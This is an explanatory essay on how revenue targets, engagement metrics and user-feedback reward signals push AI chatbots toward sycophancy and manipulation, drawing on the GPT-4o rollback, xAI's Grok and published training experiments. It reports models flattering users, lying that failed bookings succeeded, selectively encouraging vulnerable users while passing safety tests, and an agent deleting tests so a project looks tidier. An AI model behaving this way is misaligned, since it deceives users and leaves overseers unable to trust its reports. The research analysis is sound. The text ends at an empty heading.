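# How commercial incentives push AI systems towards speed, engagement and efficiency, and how regulation can change what they optimise

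## How a company's revenue comes to shape an AI system's behaviour

A commercial incentive is a financial gain that leads a company to prefer one version of its product over another. Companies that sell artificial intelligence, like other businesses, earn more when more people use their products, when each answer costs less to produce, and when they release a new product before a rival does. These incentives can shape the product's behaviour more directly than is usual in other industries. The developer of a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT trains the underlying model by repeatedly adjusting it according to scores, rather than writing a fixed script, so the people who choose the scores have a large say in how the chatbot treats its users.

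A company's need for revenue shapes an AI system's behaviour through the targets and metrics that guide its development. Managers set a target that should raise revenue, such as growth in the number of regular users. The team working towards that target needs a number to watch from week to week, so it adopts a proxy metric, an easy measurement that stands in for a hard one. For instance, the share of users who come back within seven days might stand in for how useful they find the product. The team then uses the metric to decide which version of the model to release, or builds it into the reward signal, the score that determines which answers training makes more likely.

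Revenue can shape an AI system's behaviour without harming users. People often return to things that help them, so the number of times they return can be a fairly good measure of usefulness. A claim that a company's metric works against its users needs evidence about that particular metric and product.

### Speed, engagement and efficiency

Commercial pressure pushes AI systems mostly towards speed, engagement and efficiency. Speed means both releasing a product early and answering quickly once it is out. Quick answers are themselves worth money. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a paper by Microsoft engineers, cites research from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in which delays of a few hundred milliseconds badly hurt revenue and users' experience. Engagement is the amount of use, which companies count in time, messages, sessions or return visits.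 Efficiency is output per unit of cost, which for a chatbot means roughly how many acceptable answers the company gets from a given amount of computing. Even a small saving per answer is worth a lot of effort because computing bills are so large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the share-offering documents of the company that develops the Claude models, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

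Speed, engagement and efficiency are not bad in themselves, since users also like fast, absorbing and cheap products. The problem is that measures of them omit effects that come late, fall on other people or are hard to count. Long-term responsibility here means attention to those effects. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) lists several that social media metrics omit. Clicks, shares and session length measure what a user does now, but not the user's cognitive health years later, the particular vulnerability of adolescents, or the welfare of people who never used the platform but live with the misinformation it spreads. The paper also singles out irreversible losses, such as when a coding agent told to clean up a software project deletes the tests, leaving the project tidier in appearance but harder to repair. These illustrations from a position paper help define the term, but they do not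 show how often such damage happens.

### What each revenue model rewards

OpenAI earns money in all of the main ways, and each rewards something different. Eastmoney's *OpenAI广告业务上线约200天 年化营收规模突破10亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, lists enterprise services, consumer subscriptions, usage-based fees when other companies' software uses its models, and now advertising.

| Source of revenue | The company earns more when | Likely pull on the product |
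|---|---|---|
| Subscription at a flat fee | people join and renew | be worth keeping, and keep each answer cheap |
| Advertising | people see adverts and act on them | more visits, longer visits, more clicks |
| Usage fees | customers run more text through the model | more work per customer, longer outputs |
| Enterprise contract | an organisation's buyers sign and renew | satisfy the buyer on price, reliability and savings |

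Under a flat fee, someone who chats for three hours a day adds to the company's computing costs and brings in nothing extra, while under advertising every additional hour gives the company more space to sell. Subscription businesses also have reasons to watch engagement, because people who stop using a subscription tend to cancel it. The incentive created by advertising depends on how the adverts are priced. ChatGPT's adverts often appear after the answer, and advertisers pay for most of them by the click or by result, according to Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026). Under that pricing, a user's attention is worth little until the user acts on the advert.

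Under usage fees, customers pay by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, so a model that uses more tokens to finish a task brings in more money for the same work. Customers can see the extra charges on their bills, which limits this incentive. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes the company's revenue, about 80% of it from enterprises, as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", so dissatisfied customers can cut their usage. Some were talking of doing so by the middle of 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported corporate resistance to the cost of AI. Still, the reward for growing existing accounts is very large. Sacra, a research firm that profiles technology companies, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at approximately 900%, meaning that existing customers were together paying about nine times what they had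 paid in the earlier period.

Under an enterprise contract, the person who pays for the product is not the person who uses it. A firm that buys a customer-service chatbot may judge it by how cheaply it closes complaints, and the people complaining have no say in whether the contract is renewed. This matters more than public discussion of addictive chatbots suggests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that enterprise customers brought in more than half of the company's revenue, as 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Company-wide revenue shares are still weak evidence about any one product, because the same company can have a consumer chatbot team whose target is daily use.

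### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, a 1975 paper he later updated (Kerr, 1995), the management scholar Steven Kerr gave the standard explanation of why a company would aim at a stand-in for what it wants. In one of his cases, an insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when they received too little but mostly kept quiet when they received too much. The company also required clerks to pay a certain percentage of claims within two days, which discouraged them from writing to a doctor to clear up an ambiguity. New clerks soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

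The clerks were honest, but the company had rewarded silence and speed while hoping for accuracy. Kerr attributes such mismatches partly to managers' fondness for simple, quantifiable standards and partly to some parts of a job being much easier to see than others. His common examples include firms that hope for "total quality" but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects, a pattern also seen in AI releases. He also allows that the people who give out the rewards are sometimes getting just what they want, whatever they say in public.

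Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that modern organisations often must serve two contradictory goals, and that an apparently inconsistent reward structure can be a sensible way to do this. If they are right, a gap between what an AI company rewards and what it says it hopes for does not prove a fault. It does raise the question of what inside the company supports the unrewarded goal.

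### How a metric reaches the model

The reward works on a language model through training, rather than through pay and habit as it does on a clerk. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The company takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then gives the model prompts, rates its responses, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less so. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

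People cannot rate millions of answers by hand, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each answer a score. If d is the first score minus the second, the predicted chance that a rater picks the first answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. Asking raters which answer is more engaging, rather than which is more accurate, can therefore produce quite a different chatbot from the same starting model.

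Revenue also shapes a system through the company's decision about which version to release. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version or a new one and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the product. The company has to choose beforehand which measure will decide the winner. Kohavi and colleagues report that when Microsoft tested six designs of a house-search box, it judged them by average revenue per user, which the best design raised by almost 10%. They also report that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, which is the main reason engineers trust such tests over their own judgement.

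*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes the two routes working together at Meta, in the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of user engagement. Raters ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, and the team trained reward models on the rankings. It trained other models on live traffic to predict, for example, whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used that prediction to help select training examples. The team then ran a seven-day A/B test on each new chat model. Seven of the eight models released after launch raised engagement over the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

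Some of the extra use may reflect a better product, because the characters' success at following instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8% over the same period of development. The engagement figures don't show how much of it does, so they are not a measure of harm.

### When the measure becomes the target

In 1975, writing about monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The version now known as Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy and the real goal usually rise together because good work raises both. But when a team or a training process optimises only the proxy, it can raise the proxy in ways that contribute nothing to the goal.

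*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment that trained chatbot models partly on a prediction of whether users would leave a "love" reaction. It compared a baseline with a moderate and an aggressive version on at least a million prompts each. Giving the prediction more weight brought more love reactions, but the aggressive version also began to end conversations for no good reason, perhaps because users tend to "love" a warm goodbye. Ending conversations needlessly doesn't help a company that wants engagement, so over-optimisation can defeat the company's aim as well as the user's. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when a GPT-4o update that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings turned out to be markedly sycophantic, too ready to flatter and agree.

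A metric can mislead even when nobody is trying to raise it. A bug in an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once gave users very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and the adverts looked better beside bad results. The team then broke monthly queries down into the number of users, times sessions per user, times queries per session. More queries per session may only mean that people are struggling, whereas more sessions per user suggests that they were satisfied enough to come back, so Bing made sessions per user a key part of its test criterion. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on A/B testing, that the criterion weighs revenue against such measures of users' experience because revenue alone could justify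 filling the site with adverts.

Return visits are a better proxy than raw queries, but using them assumes that people come back because the product helped them. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot that helps people with household bills, each on 1,000 users. Version A solves the problem for 700 of them and version B for 500. Of the users whose problem was solved, 20% return the next week with a new one, while 60% of the rest return to try again. Version A then has 140 + 180 = 320 returning users, and version B has 100 + 300 = 400. B has more returning users because it solves fewer problems, even though nobody designed it to hook them.

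With the two rates swapped, 60% of satisfied users return and only 20% of frustrated ones. Version A then has 480 returning users and B has 400, so the better product scores higher on the metric. In this example, whether the metric favours the better product depends on whether success or failure is more likely to bring a person back, which a company can find out.

Research on real chatbots links engagement both to improvement in users' health and to troubling conversations. *SAGE* (2026) reports on Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, whose standing instructions the team tunes mainly to get users to return the next day. The team chose that measure over clinical ones because software logs it automatically, without surveys. It defends the choice by arguing that Ash users who engage more also improve more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. *Characterizing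 Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would run more than twice as long. A message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience predicted that it would run more than 50% longer. Both findings are correlations. People who are recovering may find it easier to keep up with an app, and people who are already infatuated may both write longer and draw out more romantic replies.

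## Tracing a system's behaviour back to a company target

A company may have an engagement target and a chatbot that flatters people without the first having caused the second. To connect them, an investigator has to follow the number from the managers who set it to the training run or release decision that it influenced. The work has five steps:

1. Name the behaviour narrowly enough to count it. "Manipulative" is too vague. "Praises business plans that most people would call bad" is something a tester can check on an old and a new version.
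2. Find the metric that the behaviour raises. The best evidence is an A/B test in which the version that did more of it also scored higher.
3. Find who was responsible for that metric, which means whose goals included it and whether those people could also hold back a release.
4. Find where the metric entered the system. It may have been in the reward signal, in the choice of training examples, in the written instructions that a deployer gives the model, or in the decision about which version to release.
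5. Rule out other explanations. The most convincing way is to train the model again without the suspected signal and see whether the behaviour disappears.

The last two steps are the hardest for outsiders, who rarely see reward weights, test results or discarded versions of a model. They have to rely on company statements, leaked documents and what employees tell reporters. Governments can demand more information. In June 2026, a large group of US states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

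### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it in April 2025, and published an explanation on 2 May. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously.

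OpenAI said the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. A tester could have sent the old and new versions the same hundred bad ideas and counted the answers like that from each, but OpenAI's release checks at the time did not include a test for sycophancy.

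OpenAI had narrowed many candidate updates to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, then tried those on some of its users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI also says that people in the test seemed to like the new model, and it lists usage patterns among the things such tests measure, but it doesn't mention daily returns. The Times is the only source for that finding and for the name HH.

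Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial at OpenAI, where researchers had judged their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. A separate team, Model Behavior, looked after the chatbot's tone. HH brought the product team's interest in return rates into conflict with Model Behavior's judgement of how the chatbot spoke to people.

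#### How users' approval entered training

OpenAI says that the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and the update's other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't give the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training compares two replies to a weak business plan. The frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the chance of a thumbs-up, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 90% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If it carries 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64, even though nobody made flattery a target.

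OpenAI is more cautious about the cause than the Times. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, including to memory and data freshness, may each have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a single cause, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes a version retrained without the thumbs signal, which would have separated that signal's effect from those of the other changes.

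A company can train a chatbot towards retention without putting retention in the reward, by rewarding user feedback that correlates with it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained chatbots to earn "love" reactions, a signal the team chose partly because it tracked retention. Among new users of Meta's assistant, a ten-percentage-point higher share of love reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. These correlations come from Meta's data, not OpenAI's.

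OpenAI's use of such signals went beyond one update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the shift towards user feedback significantly raised the number of daily users on internal dashboards. One person who had worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". According to a longer text of the article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed people two answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

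According to the same article, early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals did little better on its internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and pick one. Users may have noticed real qualities that the internal tests missed, such as clear writing. Still, if the model had mainly learned to please users, we would expect its popularity to rise without much improvement in measured ability.

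#### How user metrics decided the launch

Before the launch, the Model Behavior team tried HH by hand in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that the model felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise. OpenAI also says some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly" off.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which judged the chatbot's tone, had opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. But the employees' account implies that the team had already identified the fault, whereas OpenAI's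 implies that managers overrode only a vague unease.

OpenAI writes that it had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on testers' subjective doubts, and that it launched because of the positive signals from users. It calls this "the wrong call". The company itself confirms the link between a user metric and the release, so the conclusion doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

### After the rollback

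OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, from late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly that recent updates left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

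*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead says that OpenAI restored a version from November 2024. OpenAI's phrase "the previous GPT‑4o version" fits GG better, since GG came directly before HH, but it isn't conclusive. If the Times is right, the rollback removed only the flattery that HH had added to an already sycophantic model.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Whether that would help depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Meta's researchers list retention and engagement among their "long-term satisfaction metrics", and a chatbot that people return to because it flatters them would score well on both.

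In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less agreeable, and many users protested that it was cold. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees described the message to the Times, which is the only source for the 5% figure. The Journal separately reports an October "code orange" and a push to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

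OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is a fair defence of the metric if people mostly return because the chatbot helped them. The memo shows what managers wanted to raise, but not what staff changed to raise it. Faster answers or a new feature could also bring in 5% more people.

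The training method came up again in a December memo, in which Altman called for "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena. OpenAI said it had by then adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. ChatGPT still missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o, despite protests from people attached to it. Fortune (2026) put the model's remaining daily users at 0.1% of the total, or perhaps 100,000 people, so OpenAI stood to lose little by retiring it.

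A company target can also discourage proposals without being part of a reward signal, which leaves much less evidence. After a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked the heaviest use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes, OpenAI's safety researchers considered nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it, and the idea lapsed for months. They may have hesitated because of usage targets, or because some colleagues considered the study too small and loosely designed.

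### xAI's "user active seconds"

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026, that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, championed "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting from the spring of 2025. The metric measures how long people spend conversing with xAI's chatbot, Grok. The report cites two people familiar with the meetings.

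The clearest evidence of where the aim entered the product comes from the written instructions for Grok's companions, characters that users can chat with, which the Post obtained. One character, Ani, was instructed to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous. Another was instructed to "toss in a fun question or a random story" whenever a conversation stalled. Such instructions would directly add active seconds. xAI had also once told staff to skip sexual content when labelling Grok's outputs for training, so that the model would not learn to produce it, but two people said this had changed by the summer of 2025.

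The active-seconds metric explains less about Grok's sexualised images of real people, because it measures conversation rather than image-making. xAI built its image-editing tools into the social network X in December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimates that Grok then generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned of unlawful images, and xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Musk's taste is another possible explanation, since xAI had marketed Grok as edgy from the start. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in early January than in early December, but the scandal had also made Grok famous by then, so the rise doesn't show that looser limits attracted people.

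Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's request for comment, and X did not respond to a separate request. Musk said publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that the company fixes the fault when hostile prompts get around these refusals.

### Experiments on the training step

OpenAI and xAI changed many things at once, so neither case shows what the choice of reward does by itself. To test that, researchers can train a model for an audience's approval and compare it with the original.

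El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote pairs of messages about a real product, election candidate or news story. A second AI model, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between the messages, and training made the model more likely to write the one the majority chose. In the variant shown here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared the trained model with the original in new contests, where each would win half if they were equally persuasive. They used a third model to flag deception, meaning misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

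| Task | Model | Wins above 50% | Deceptive messages, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% to 1.3% | +40% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% to 2.6% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% to 7.2% | +27% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% to 6.4% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% to 4.8% | +189% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% to 5.5% | −29% |

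Each row above describes one model trained in one way, so the pairs differ from some of the better-known ones in the paper's abstract. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and those figures come from different models.

Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The size of the effect is much less certain. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, so Qwen's 40% rise in misleading sales pitches is an increase from about 9 pitches to about 13. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, but deception fell in Llama's posts.

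Results also changed when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches still rose, by 18% on average across both models and both training methods. Election disinformation did not rise on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four combinations. So rewarding a model for winning can make it more deceptive, but how often this happens depends heavily on the audience and the model.

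Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to the GPT-4o case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, a Llama model tried to book a flight or other ticket with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

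In another task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Williams and colleagues set up the task so that only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

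Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about success and instead steered people away from booking. A general safety test or an average over all users can therefore miss the behaviour being traced. Investigators should look separately at vulnerable groups and read the conversations that earned the highest ratings.

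In both experiments, AI models played the users. Williams and colleagues decided in advance which simulated users would reward harmful answers, so their result shows what training can do if such people exist, but not how common they are. They argue that a small minority is enough for training to produce harmful behaviour. Real people can check a claim, return a product or stop trusting a seller, and El and Zou accept that this might reduce deception. In their one check with humans, people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive to people, but it doesn't test whether people would reward the deceptive ones.

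Meta's experiment with love reactions used real people. Meta kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and raised the weight on love from zero to 0.1 and then 0.3. Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, while the score from a separate model of helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Users therefore gave more approval to chatbots that scored lower on Meta's own measure of helpfulness. However, the love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, so training for approval doesn't always lead a chatbot to prolong conversations, as testers found HH did, among other faults.

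### Was GPT-4o a testing failure?

The simplest alternative to the incentive explanation is that OpenAI's testing missed the sycophancy. The company had no release test for it, and each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI began the rollback three days after completing the rollout, although the update had done well with users. A company that put users returning each day above everything else would probably have kept it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company promised that behaviour problems could block future launches. GPT-5 was then less validating, which suggests that OpenAI could reduce the behaviour without giving up its interest in return visits.

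The missing test explains how the flattery got through, but not why the model erred towards flattery. If a company releases the version that users like best, A/B tests will screen out curt models but not sycophantic ones, so gaps in the other tests will tend to let sycophantic models through. OpenAI also had reason to look for the problem, since its staff had been discussing the risk and its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

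The speed of the correction is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it depended on who complained. OpenAI's most vocal users found HH's flattery absurd, while people who believed it had little reason to object. In March, before HH, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In August, users who missed the warmer model complained, which led OpenAI to bring it back.

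The evidence supports a limited version of the incentive explanation. OpenAI confirms that it added users' approval to training and that users' positive response outweighed the testers' doubts. The claim that users' daily returns influenced the choice of HH comes from four employees, with some support from the Journal's account of dashboards. Neither newspaper shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, though ArcaMax reports that Florida alleges in a lawsuit that the company engineered ChatGPT to prolong conversations by agreeing with users. OpenAI could test the training explanation by rebuilding the April update without the thumbs-up signal and publishing how often each version flattered people.

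## Measuring whether engagement and user welfare come apart

User welfare is how well off a product leaves people, judged on reflection and over time. Return visits alone can't show whether a change, such as the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering, improves or harms it.

Records of use would be enough to measure welfare if people always did what they thought best for themselves. Economists call inferring what people want from what they do "revealed preference". *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right, so the host can't tell from the amount eaten alone whether the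 guest wants more.

### Two selves sharing one user

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model in which an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of one user. The user sees a series of items, which are posts or videos in the paper but could equally be a chatbot's replies. If an item tempts the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Only when it doesn't can the reflective self decide whether to leave. The model counts the reflective self's judgement as the user's real interest, and uses four quantities:

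- v is the average value of an item that the reflective self still wants.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self to continue, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. At first the reflective self is still benefiting. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user carries on for as long as the impulsive self stays tempted, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W, because the user gives up something else and gets nothing in return. So:

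Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, the reflective self keeps the user away altogether.

Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5, q is 0.9 and p is 0.5. The user wants 10 items and gains 0.5 from each, then sits through one more at a cost of 1. The visit lasts 11 items and is worth 4. The company now tries some changes:

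| Version | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 12/13) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Harder to stop (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still (p = 5/6) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

An A/B test that measured visit length would score the second and third versions equally, at 27% above the original. Yet the second version raises the value of a visit by more than a third, while the third version cuts it by three-quarters. If the company raises p any further, the user quits. A team that made its product steadily harder to stop using would therefore see use climb until people quit "cold turkey".

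Temptation isn't always bad for users, because things that are hard to put down are often better. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.3 + 0.4p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the visit from 10 items to 11 and raises its value from 3 to 4. Raising p again, to 0.8, lengthens the visit to 14 items but lowers its value to 2.2, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

The company in this model only wants its users to be happy, but it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. Changing how a company earns its money would not correct that mistake. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that users accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them. People who overestimate this would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off.

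### Asking users what they endorse

The easiest way to get more evidence is to ask people whether they wanted what they got. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a ranking by what users said they wanted to see. One version of the stated-preference ranking greatly reduced the amplification of posts hostile to the other political side, without showing people more from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to reorder, so a full feed might behave differently. They also warn that ranking by stated preference could show people more of what they already agree with. Platforms rarely have such answers, although they record every click.

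People's ratings of a chatbot can change as they keep using it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, while others avoided one. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, and people never found those versions more helpful. A developer that trains on ratings of single conversations would overestimate how much people will like such a chatbot a month later.

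Asking people later doesn't reveal an effect they haven't noticed. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied one such effect, that of flattering advice on people who have quarrelled with someone. They first measured how common such advice is. Across 11 leading models, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

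They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In each, some people got a reply endorsing their behaviour and others got one disapproving of it.

| People | What they did | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | read a reply about an imagined quarrel, in a warm or a neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
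| 801 | read a reply that they were told came from an AI or from a person | +43% | −21% |
| 800 | discussed a real quarrel of their own in a live chat | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly changed these effects. When people wrote to the other party, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

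People nevertheless preferred the flattering adviser. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted its competence and integrity more. In the live chats, they rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. A company that chose between the two versions based on satisfaction or intention to return would pick the one that left people less willing to make amends.

The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, so part of the gap may come from disapproval making people contrite. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured people's intentions after one exchange, not their later behaviour.

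Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare flattery with neutrality. In a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people, the flattering version did not lead participants to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that Cheng and colleagues would have found smaller effects with a neutral comparison. People still tended to prefer flattery. When 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to go on talking to the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

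### Paying people to stop, or letting them set limits

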